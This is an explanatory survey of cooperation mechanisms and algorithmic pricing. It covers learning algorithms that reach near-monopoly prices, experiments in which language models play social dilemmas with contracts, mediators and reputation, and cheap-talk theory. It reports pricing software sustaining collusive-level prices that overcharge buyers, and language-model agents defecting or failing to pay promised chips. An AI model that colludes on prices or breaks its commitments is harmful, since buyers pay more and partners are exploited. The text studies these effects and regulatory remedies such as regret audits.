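Suppose the optimiser draws a random price between 0 and 1 in every round and ignores everything the learner does. If the learner charges *x*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *x* and earns *x*(1 − *x*) on average. The learner comes to charge 0.5, which maximises this average, and earns 0.25. The optimiser sells whenever its own draw is below 0.5, which earns it 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, even though the optimiser can't punish anyone.

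The optimiser can do better with a different distribution. Suppose its price is above *x* with probability 0.37/*x* for any *x* between 0.37 (approximately 1/*e*) and 1, and is exactly 1 in 37% of draws. The learner then earns 0.37 from any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, so buyers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this average numerically for up to 200 available prices.

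The optimiser resembles the slow seller in the earlier example because it sticks to a pricing policy while the learner adapts. It could undercut the learner's high price and take every customer, but only until the learner adapted. If the learner also has no "swap regret", meaning that it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, the optimiser can't earn appreciably more in the long run by switching to a different algorithm. The learner can't either, so the two programs form an approximate equilibrium.

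#### How much the theorem proves

The general theorem shows that when any no-regret learner faces any optimiser that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. The paper calls prices that achieve this "near-monopoly". But the proof guarantees the optimiser only about 1% of monopoly revenue, which is less than a competitive price of 0.02 would bring in if sellers could choose among 100 prices. The figure of 0.74 comes from the numerical work and requires an optimiser that has found the best fixed distribution.

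Fixed demand also makes high prices unusually attractive, since no buyer leaves the market before the price reaches 1. The theorem extends to markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price. In both versions, each seller sees the full distribution its rival draws prices from, whereas a real seller would have to estimate it from individual prices.

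The high prices depend on the difference between the two programs. If both sellers use programs with no swap regret, average prices become competitive. The same happens in the simplest model if both use widely used no-regret methods that favour whichever price has earned most on average so far. A program can therefore lead to competitive prices against a copy of itself and still support high prices against a different program.

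### Whether people delegate their prices

These models assume that sellers install the software and leave it alone. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people choose whether to do so. Their 300 participants played five repeated pricing games in pairs, with a 95% chance of another round after each one. In each round, both players chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and the seller with the lower price served all 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4.

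The available algorithm had learned its strategy through Q-learning before the experiment and no longer changed. It started at the monopoly price of 4, charged 1 after being undercut, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1. A single undercut earned the other seller 210 points over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

One group set all prices themselves. A second could hand their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, which made delegation binding. A third could receive the algorithm's recommendations and override them. The table shows the average of the lower price in each pair.

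| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Binding delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations available | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Participants chose the algorithm about 53% of the time when delegation was binding and 82% of the time when they could override it. Both rates fell over the five games. When both sellers delegated, the price stayed at 4, but after the first game both delegated in only about a quarter of pairs. About half the pairs had one person and one algorithm, and their prices were lower. When the algorithm only made recommendations, participants tended to follow its price cuts but often did not return to the high price afterwards.

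Prices were lower when participants could override the algorithm, which fits the idea that it raises prices through commitment. But the commitment was only partly visible, since participants had to guess whether their partner had delegated. Companies may also be more disciplined than people playing five games in a laboratory. This algorithm relied on punishment and worked best when both sellers used it, so the experiment doesn't test the models in which one seller's faster software is enough to raise prices.

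### Does "collusion" fit?

Economists disagree about what "collusion" means. Calvano and colleagues define it narrowly, requiring reward and punishment, which excludes high prices set by mistake. Their definition follows Joseph Harrington, whom *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also cites. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) applies the term to independent algorithms that learn to charge more than the competitive price, and Bichler and colleagues define it similarly.

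Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that the narrow definition misses a case, because their sellers neither threaten each other nor fail to optimise. Still, the optimiser avoids undercutting because it would lose once the learner adapted, much as a colluding seller avoids it for fear of a price war. But a price war costs the punisher money, while the learner lowers its price only because that has become more profitable. Even this distinction can be hard to draw. Brown and MacKay describe a fast seller's automatic undercutting as a threat in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, although in their 2023 model it is the seller's best reply.

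The narrow definition is more useful for explaining why prices are high, since high prices sustained by a threat call for a different remedy than those that are not. It is a poor guide to harm, because buyers pay the same either way. A broader definition among economists would not make these prices illegal in the United States, where illegality depends on an agreement. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) conclude that antitrust law cannot solve the problem and propose regulating when and how firms set prices.

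Another approach is to audit the programs' regret instead of looking for threats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) presents one such proposal, by Jason Hartline and colleagues. In the example where buyers pay 0.74, an audit of the learner would show nothing wrong, but an audit of the optimiser would show that it earned 0.37 a round when a fixed price just below the learner's would have earned nearly 1. The audit would therefore have to cover every seller. The slow seller charging 0.714 would still be hard to catch, because it could have earned only about 0.4% more against the same rival price.

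Regulators could instead limit how often sellers change their prices. A common weekly schedule would remove the fast seller's advantage, but simultaneous updates can help Q-learners without memory keep prices high. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest restricting the use of rivals' prices. This would weaken both fast undercutting and learned punishment, though a learning program could still adapt to its rival through its own sales.

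## Contracts and mediators compared with repetition

Repetition can sustain cooperation without outside help, but only if the players are likely enough to meet again. With a third party, two players can cooperate even if they meet only once. The third party can act for them, as a mediator, or enforce a contract that penalizes defecting.

### The dilemma with a mediator

A mediator is a third party that acts for the players who delegate to it, following a rule it publishes in advance. Suppose the rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, player A earns the following.

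| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| **A cooperates** | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| **A defects** | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns 15 points more if B delegates too. The payoffs are the same as with the flexible lawyer, but the players share one mediator, so they don't have to find compatible commitments. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone also gets 25.

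The rule for a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and defecting would still earn more whatever B did.

### The dilemma with a contract

A contract is an agreed set of payments that depend on what the players do. Suppose A and B agree that a player who defects pays the other 15 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

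| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 40, 40 | 27, 35 |
| **A defects** | 35, 27 | 25, 25 |

Cooperating now earns A 5 points more than defecting if B cooperates, and 2 points more if B defects. Both therefore cooperate, so neither has to pay.

A smaller payment would be less reliable. With a payment of 12 points, a lone defector gets 38 and a lone cooperator gets 24, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Only a payment above 13 points makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

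The contract takes effect only if both sign. A risks nothing by signing, because if B refuses, they play the original game and A gets 25. But if A expects B to refuse, A also gains nothing by signing, so mutual refusal followed by mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation, contracts, repetition and reputation. Under reputation, players get a new partner each round but can see that partner's record. The researchers prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in principle. If every player prefers some combination of actions to an equilibrium of the single round, each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium with that combination's payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough δ.

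The proof adapts grim trigger to each mechanism. With a mediator or a contract, all players propose the same terms, accept only those terms, and defect if any other terms win. Under reputation, each player starts in good standing and loses that standing by defecting on a partner in good standing. Everyone cooperates with partners in good standing and defects against the rest. To apply this rule, a player must know whether its partner's past defections were justified, which depends on the standing of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.

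Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theorem also assumes that players can see the whole history. If they see only recent rounds, as in the experiments, the proof for repetition and reputation gives an ordinary equilibrium, in which players might not want to carry out their threats.

### Six models in four dilemmas

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models could see the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed terms and then voted for every proposal it approved of. Each model could then choose whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

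Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money and the recipient decides whether to share the proceeds. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after better-scoring models have spread through the population.

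| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
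| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much. It did so about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

The overall ranking depends a good deal on the choice of games. Repetition did about as well as mediation and contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, better than either in the trust game, and much worse in the other two games.

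The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of models played each game only three times, so the combined results are much more reliable than any single result. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude may have accepted terms that others exploited, but the standard error of its score is 0.62 points. Tewolde and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the combined results.

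#### When successful models spread

To calculate the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of simulated selection. In each step, models that scored above average against the current population became more common. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection made cooperation almost universal.

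Selection also nearly closed the gap between repetition and contracts, which suggests that much of the original gap came from models that handled repetition badly. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six fixed models. None of them could learn a new way to exploit the others, and a population that started with only defectors would have remained all defectors.

#### Changing the chance of another round

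Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models scored 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9, so changing δ made no clear difference. Neither did showing the models two or four past rounds instead of three.

This is weak evidence that the models ignored the future. Their payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, so grim trigger could sustain cooperation only if δ was at least 0.5. Even at δ = 0.7, a player needed to be only 43% confident in its partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. A self-interested player could reasonably have cooperated at all three values of δ tested, since none was below the threshold.

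The reputation results are harder to reconcile with the theory. When models saw only their partner's own record, their score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem shows that each mechanism has a cooperative equilibrium, but not how easily players can find it. Once two players have signed the 15-point contract, cooperating is better for each, whatever the other does. Choosing to cooperate then takes the same simple reasoning that leads these models to defect in an ordinary single round. In a repeated game, the best strategy depends on the partner's strategy, and permanent defection is one of many equilibria. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents do better when they can easily see what a mechanism changes and how to respond.

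Contracts also work well in groups because they can penalize only the free-rider. In the repeated public goods game, a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts anyone still contributing. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of this game and of the traveler's dilemma, before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate.

Changing partners makes punishment even harder. Under reputation, a victim may not meet the offender again, so other players have to punish on its behalf, and they may then look like offenders themselves. The models were less willing to cooperate with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of their explanations under reputation,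 far more than under any other mechanism. Adding the records of earlier partners lowered the models' scores, even though it should have helped them recognise justified punishment.

Another advantage of mediation and contracts was that a weak model could accept terms written by a stronger one, whereas in a repeated game each model had to come up with its own strategy. In most games, the players unanimously approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Writing a good contract for the trust game, where the two players have different roles, was harder for every model except Claude. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was a good one, which helps explain why mediation scored lower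 than contracts before selection.

Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism. For example, a reputation system might do better if the players could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a very different ranking. The researchers gave models 1,535 stories about risks from AI, such as a choice between limiting autonomous weapons and building them faster, and added a description of a mechanism to the prompt. A mediator raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. But this mediator only recommended an action to each player, and the models did not write or negotiate the contracts.

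In the stories based on the game of chicken, contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models often went straight when told the other side would swerve. An agreement can therefore backfire if it shows each player what the other will do without making it worthwhile to comply.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Real agreements often cover a series of actions, and one side may have to do its part long before the other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a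 player who doesn't gets nothing.

In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. Without a contract, an average of 32% of promised payments were not made when due. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, though some players failed to pay because they had run out of chips.

Other groups could negotiate a contract before the first move. For a coded contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares, colours and who would give the chips, which both players had to accept. The software then transferred the chips automatically, and a player who lacked the chips it owed scored zero. For a natural-language contract, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn to check whether the agreement covered a proposed move. Under a third type of contract, players shared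 the points they earned for reaching the goal. The table shows averages for six models, each playing against a copy of itself.

| | Share of the maximum joint score, all boards | Both players finish, on boards where each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 61% |
| Coded contract | 89% | 79% |
| Natural-language contract | 75% | 46% |

Contracts that shared points raised the joint score only to 78%.

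The natural-language contracts were about as generous as the coded ones, with both covering about 2.6 squares per game. On boards where each player needed the other, the two needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with natural-language contracts proposed fewer of these deals (1.4 per game, compared with 3.0 for players with coded contracts) and cited their existing contract more often when they turned down a deal (94% of the time, compared with 74%). They seem to have relied too heavily on an incomplete agreement.

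Misreading by the judge probably played little part. Only three of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts were mistakes, although this count excludes any moves it wrongly refused.

Coded contracts helped some models much more than others. Qwen3-30B's joint score rose from 52% of the maximum to 82%, while Llama Maverick's was already at 97% without a contract and stayed about the same. On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% on average and left the stronger player's about the same. A self-interested stronger player would have asked for something in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed opportunities to do so and settled for balanced terms.

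In contracts that shared points, the player who opened the negotiation got about 60% of the agreed points, even on boards where neither player had a stronger position. So the order of moves can affect a contract's terms even when both players must agree to them.

Most models played each board only once, and none played against a different model. The results therefore don't show whether a weak model would do as well when negotiating with a more capable one.

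### Enforcement and payment

A contract depends on someone who can observe the players' actions and collect the payments. In these experiments the software did both, so no agent could refuse to pay. Between agents owned by different companies, a court, a platform or an automatic payment system would have to do this. Players must similarly trust a mediator not to break its published rule. Cooperation based on a contract or a mediator is only partly endogenous, because the agents may choose the terms but an outsider makes them binding.

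Payments may also be impossible. The 15-point contract assumes that a point lost by A is worth a point to B, but two charities with different causes might not value each other's money equally. Or an agent that defects could lack the funds to pay. Mediation avoids both problems because the players transfer nothing.

These mechanisms can also support cooperation that harms others. For example, two shops could let a single mediator set their prices, and it could charge the high price for both, so buyers would pay more. Tewolde argues that tests should also check who gains from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

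### Why both sides should have to agree

In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that this can fail when players make binding offers separately instead of signing a contract together. It can fail even if the players know all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing, because each player designs its offers to benefit itself, which may reduce their total payoff.

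In one example, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2.1 points if they defect alone. Both then do best by cooperating. But according to *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003), A can do better by promising only 1.5. B still cooperates, because it ends up with 0.5 points instead of 0. A defects, pays the 1.5 and keeps 2.5 points instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating.

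The same tactic fails with payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12. A would have to pay B at least 13 points to keep it cooperating, which would leave A with at most 37, less than the 40 it gets from mutual cooperation. The danger therefore depends on the payoffs. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite a proof by Ziss that the efficient outcome cannot be achieved in "certain" prisoner's dilemmas.

An offer of payment can work as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a version of chicken in which the best total comes from A swerving and B going straight, which gives A 1 point and B 2. A can promise to pay B 20 points if that happens. Swerving while B goes straight would then leave A with -19 points, so A will certainly go straight, and B swerves. A gets 2 points and B gets nothing.

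Yamada's solution makes every promise depend on all players accepting all the promises. If A lowers its payment, B can refuse, and then the whole agreement lapses. The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested have a similar safeguard, since they take effect only if everyone signs.

Geffner and colleagues propose a method for players who cannot cancel each other's promises. The players build up their promises in small steps, and any player can end the process after any step. With the usual payoffs and a limit of 1 point per step, A and B could each add 1 point per step to what they would pay for defecting alone. After 11 steps, a lone defector would keep only 39 points, so mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium. Mutual defection would still be one too, because a lone cooperator would get 23 points instead of 25. B can therefore credibly threaten to stop the process and defect if A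 makes a different promise at any step, and a change of 1 point is too small for A to prevent this.

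## What cheap talk can do in theory

Unlike contracts, mediators and binding commitments, ordinary conversation doesn't change the players' options or payoffs. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. For example, A can tell B that it will cooperate, then defect and still get 50 points if B cooperates.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a message with no direct effect on payoffs still affects them indirectly, through what the listener does next. If speaker and listener want similar things, a lie can hurt the speaker too. The paper therefore rejects some economists' view that listeners should ignore such messages because lying carries no direct penalty. It also rejects the assumption that players who can talk will always reach an equilibrium, and the best one available.

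### When a listener should believe a message

In one of their examples, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding one would overwhelm a less able Sally, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able, and the company learns nothing from her answer.

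Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when the interests of a sender and a receiver differ only somewhat. Suppose the sender knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. A precise report isn't credible, because the sender would always add a little. But the sender can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent. A sender with a higher number prefers 0.65, and one with a lower number prefers 0.15 because exaggerating would raise the action too far, so neither gains by lying.

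If the sender's bias is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has seven such ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no informative equilibrium exists.

Talk can also fail when interests coincide completely. If the company ignores what Sally says, she loses nothing by speaking at random, and the company then has no reason to listen. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines this "babbling equilibrium" as one in which the sender's messages don't depend on what it knows and the receiver's actions don't depend on what it hears. Every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, because people start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it.

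### Why no message helps in a single round

Sally knows a fact that the company doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, players instead talk about what they intend to do, and even a message that the listener fully believes makes no difference.

Defecting earns A 10 points more than cooperating if B cooperates, and 13 more if B defects. If A thinks, after some conversation, that B will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting is better by

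10*p* + 13(1 − *p*),

which is at least 10 points for every value of *p*. Messages can change *p*, but no value of *p* makes cooperation worthwhile. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect after every possible conversation.

The result also holds in a repeated game with a known last round, even if the players can talk before each round. Both still defect in the last round, whatever they have done or said before, so backward induction again leads them to defect in every round.

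As in the game without talk, each player must be sure that the other cares only about points and that it reasons in the same way. In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, A suspects that B might be a mechanical conditional cooperator, and A could in principle learn from a message whether it is. But a selfish B also wants A to believe that B is a conditional cooperator, and it can send any message the mechanical player would send.

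Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the single-round case with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, and the other read the slip before choosing. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept only 7 of those promises. Receivers cooperated after only 6 of the 71 promises.

Farrell and Rabin ask why textbooks put the two prisoners in separate cells if talk is useless. They give two answers. Real prisoners could threaten each other with violence, which would change the payoffs. Also, people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and someone who values it that way is not really in a prisoner's dilemma.

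### Creating, selecting and revealing

Talk might help cooperation arise from the interaction itself in three ways. It might create a cooperative equilibrium in a game that had none, help players select a cooperative equilibrium that repetition already allows, or reveal which players are willing to cooperate.

Talk can't create an equilibrium with cooperation where none exists if players care only about points. The single-round proof covers one-round games and games with a known end. In a game with a random end, the threshold of δ = 0.4 depends only on the payoffs, which messages don't change, so talk can't make cooperation an equilibrium below it.

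Cheap talk is more promising as a way to select an equilibrium. When δ is 0.5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a player should cooperate only if it is at least 72% confident that its partner will cooperate conditionally. The table shows A's expected total payoff before and after a message raises its confidence from 50% to 80%.

| A's confidence in B | A cooperates conditionally | A always defects |
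|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 71.4 | 70.0 |

The message changes A's best choice without changing any payoff. At δ = 0.75, A would have cooperated without the message, because the required confidence is only 27%. At δ = 0.3, no message could persuade A to cooperate. For players who start at even odds, talk can therefore change what they do only when δ is between 0.4 and about 0.61.

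A rational listener also needs a reason to become more confident that the sender is a conditional cooperator. By Bayes' rule, a message can raise that confidence from 50% to 80% only if conditional cooperators are four times as likely to send it as permanent defectors are. Even reaching 72% requires a ratio of 2.6, so if every cooperator promises to cooperate, at least 62% of defectors must not make the same promise.

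### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann saw no reason for them to refrain. His example in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) has the structure of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or rabbits. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8.

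A hunter who has decided to hunt rabbits earns 8 if the partner hunts the stag and 7 otherwise, so even this hunter would propose hunting the stag. Since hunters would make the same proposal whichever they planned to hunt, Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

The repeated dilemma at δ = 0.5 has the same structure. A permanent defector expects 75 points in total against a conditional cooperator and 50 against another defector, so it gains 25 points if its partner believes a false promise. If every defector makes that promise, A's confidence stays at 50% and A should defect.

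Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties a credible message might have. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to honour it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The table applies both tests to three announcements, including one in which someone who wants to eat with a friend names a restaurant.

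| Announcement | Would the sender honour it if the listener believed it? | Would only an honest sender want to make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant the sender is going to | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation in a single-round dilemma | No | No |
| Conditional cooperation in the repeated dilemma, δ = 0.5 | Yes (80 points against 75) | No |

Farrell and Rabin describe the same problem between two firms. One proposes that both restrict output and return to ordinary competition if either cheats. Even if the proposing firm plans to cheat immediately, it wants its rival to accept.

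They add that such an invitation could be self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude. This can't happen with the payoffs in the table, because a defector who has deceived its partner already has 50 points and can secure 25 in every later round, as much as permanent mutual defection would have given it. Firms that choose quantities can punish more harshly, because a rival can flood the market and push profits below the usual competitive level.

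Aumann's argument persuaded some prominent theorists, including John Harsanyi. He and Reinhard Selten had treated high payoffs for everyone as one reason to expect players to choose an equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann had convinced him to consider only which equilibrium was less risky.

### Replies to the objection

Joseph Farrell had replied in 1988 that the objection depends on when the sender decides. If B has already decided to defect, A can't rely on its promise. But if B speaks first, decides afterwards and thinks that A believed the promise, B expects 80 points from keeping it and 75 from breaking it, so B keeps the promise. A can work this out, and so has reason to believe B. In this case the message is a proposal that both players then have reason to follow, rather than a report of a decision.

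This reply shows that trust can be consistent, but not that it will arise. B will cooperate only if it is at least 72% confident that A believed the promise. Otherwise it will defect, and A will have been right to be suspicious.

Charness tested the distinction with three stag hunt games. Hunting the stag was worthwhile only if a player was confident enough that the partner would hunt it too, with a minimum confidence of 67% to 88% depending on the game. In one version, the sender marked a message before choosing an action. In another, the sender chose the action before marking the message, and the receiver knew this.

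| | Senders who announced the stag | Pairs in which both hunted it |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 16% |
| Message before action | 95% | 86% |
| Action before message | 82% | 38% |

The order of message and action made a large difference, even though a sender who planned to hunt rabbits had the same incentive to lie in both versions. Results also varied widely when the action came first. Of six groups, two hunted the stag almost every time and two soon gave it up almost completely.

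Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. In their game, talk raised the share of players who chose the riskier, more rewarding action from 19% to only 42%, although 81% said they would choose it. When both players had said so, only half followed through. In a similar game where a player who chose the safe action gained nothing by misleading the other, 96% followed through.

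When Charness ran Clark and colleagues' game in Barcelona, 84% of pairs reached the better outcome, so the payoffs alone can't explain why the two experiments had different results. In Charness's experiment, one player in each pair sent a written message, while in Clark and colleagues' experiment both players sent messages. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, or the students in the two experiments may have had different expectations of each other.

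Neither experiment used a repeated dilemma, where lying is more profitable. A successful lie raised a rabbit hunter's payoff from 70 to 80 in Charness's stag hunts, but it raises a defector's expected total from 50 to 75 in the dilemma at δ = 0.5. The high rates of coordination in Barcelona may therefore be too optimistic for repeated dilemmas.

Reaching agreement through talk is also harder when players prefer different cooperative equilibria. Suppose A proposes the unequal pattern in which it averages 45 points and B averages 26, and B proposes the reverse. Each would honour its own proposal, but the proposals conflict, so the players still have no agreement. Matthew Rabin proved in 1994 that, after enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. This guarantee is weak in the repeated dilemma, because A's favourite equilibrium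 gives B barely more than the 25 points it would get from mutual defection.

Talk can select a cooperative equilibrium when the players expect each other to take promises seriously, but the theory doesn't explain where that expectation comes from. One possible source is that some people dislike lying.

### Revealing who is willing to cooperate

Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, assume that players differ in how much they value mutual cooperation beyond its monetary payoff, and that no player can observe how much another values it. They also assume that some players who intend to defect won't lie about it.

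An invented example shows how this makes talk informative. It uses δ = 0.5 and the version of the table in which mutual cooperation pays 32 points instead of 40. A selfish player expects 64 points from mutual cooperation and 75 from exploiting a conditional cooperator, so it always defects. Suppose that half the population is selfish and the other half values a round of mutual cooperation as if it paid 42 points. The second group gains 9 points by cooperating with a conditional cooperator instead of exploiting it (84 rather than 75), but loses 13 by cooperating with a defector. These players therefore need to be at least 13/22, or about 59%, confident that the partner is a conditional cooperator. Without talk they are only 50% confident, so they defect too.

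Now suppose everyone talks before playing. All the willing players promise to cooperate, and so do two thirds of the selfish ones, while the other third won't lie. Of those who make the promise, 60% are willing to cooperate. That is just enough for a willing player to cooperate, so two willing players now do so when they meet. If all the selfish players lied, the figure would stay at 50% and the promise would be useless.

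In Kartal and Müller's model, where tastes vary continuously, any honesty among defectors makes mutual cooperation more common than in the simultaneous game without talk. With enough honesty, talk also does better than moving in turn, because it lowers the risk for both players. When players move in turn, a second mover who has seen its partner cooperate faces no risk in that round, but the first mover still does.

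They tested this with 280 participants in Vienna, using the payoffs from the example. Each person played up to 60 repeated games in one of three versions. Players in the chat version could write freely to each other before every round. The grim-trigger threshold in this game is 0.72, so the standard theory predicts that selfish players will defect in all three versions.

| | Simultaneous | In turn | Simultaneous with chat |
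|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 17% | 31% (first movers) | 79% |
| Both players cooperated, all rounds | 5% | 20% | 66% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 90% | 72% of first movers, 38% of second movers | 6% |

Kartal and Müller hired two people to classify the messages without seeing what the players had done. When both players had signalled cooperation before the first round, 91% of their choices were cooperative. When both messages were neutral, the rate was 30%, and it fell to zero as players gained experience. When both players had signalled defection, nobody cooperated. In later rounds, a partner's cooperation in the previous round raised a player's chance of cooperating by about 65 percentage points, while an exchange of cooperative messages raised it by about 28 points compared with neutral ones.

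The game has no cooperative equilibrium for selfish players, so they could not have produced these results just by agreeing on a better equilibrium. The participants must have cared about something besides their points. It is less clear whether talk revealed this or caused it. Kartal and Müller suggest that friendly messages may also make people want to return the kindness, particularly because chatting makes them less anonymous. Talk would then have changed how much players valued cooperation, as well as helping them learn about each other.

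By contrast, promises achieved almost nothing in Charness's single-round dilemma. His senders could only mark one of two options, his receivers couldn't reply, and he randomly rematched players with anonymous partners after each one-round game. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment described here tests them separately.

Talk can therefore reveal which players are willing to cooperate, provided that some are and that some of the unwilling ones won't pretend to be. If everyone cares only about points and lies whenever lying earns more of them, there are no willing cooperators to identify.

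### How talk can weaken a threat

Being able to talk might help players start cooperating, but it can also destroy that cooperation by making defections easier to forgive. Grim trigger doesn't deter defection if the players expect to forgive it. After defecting, B can propose that they resume cooperating, and A gains 15 points a round by agreeing. If B expects A to agree, B gains 10 points by defecting and loses nothing later.

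Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria avoid this problem. They call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if its plan has no point at which both players would rather be at another point in the plan. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment. Permanent defection passes because its plan is the same at every point.

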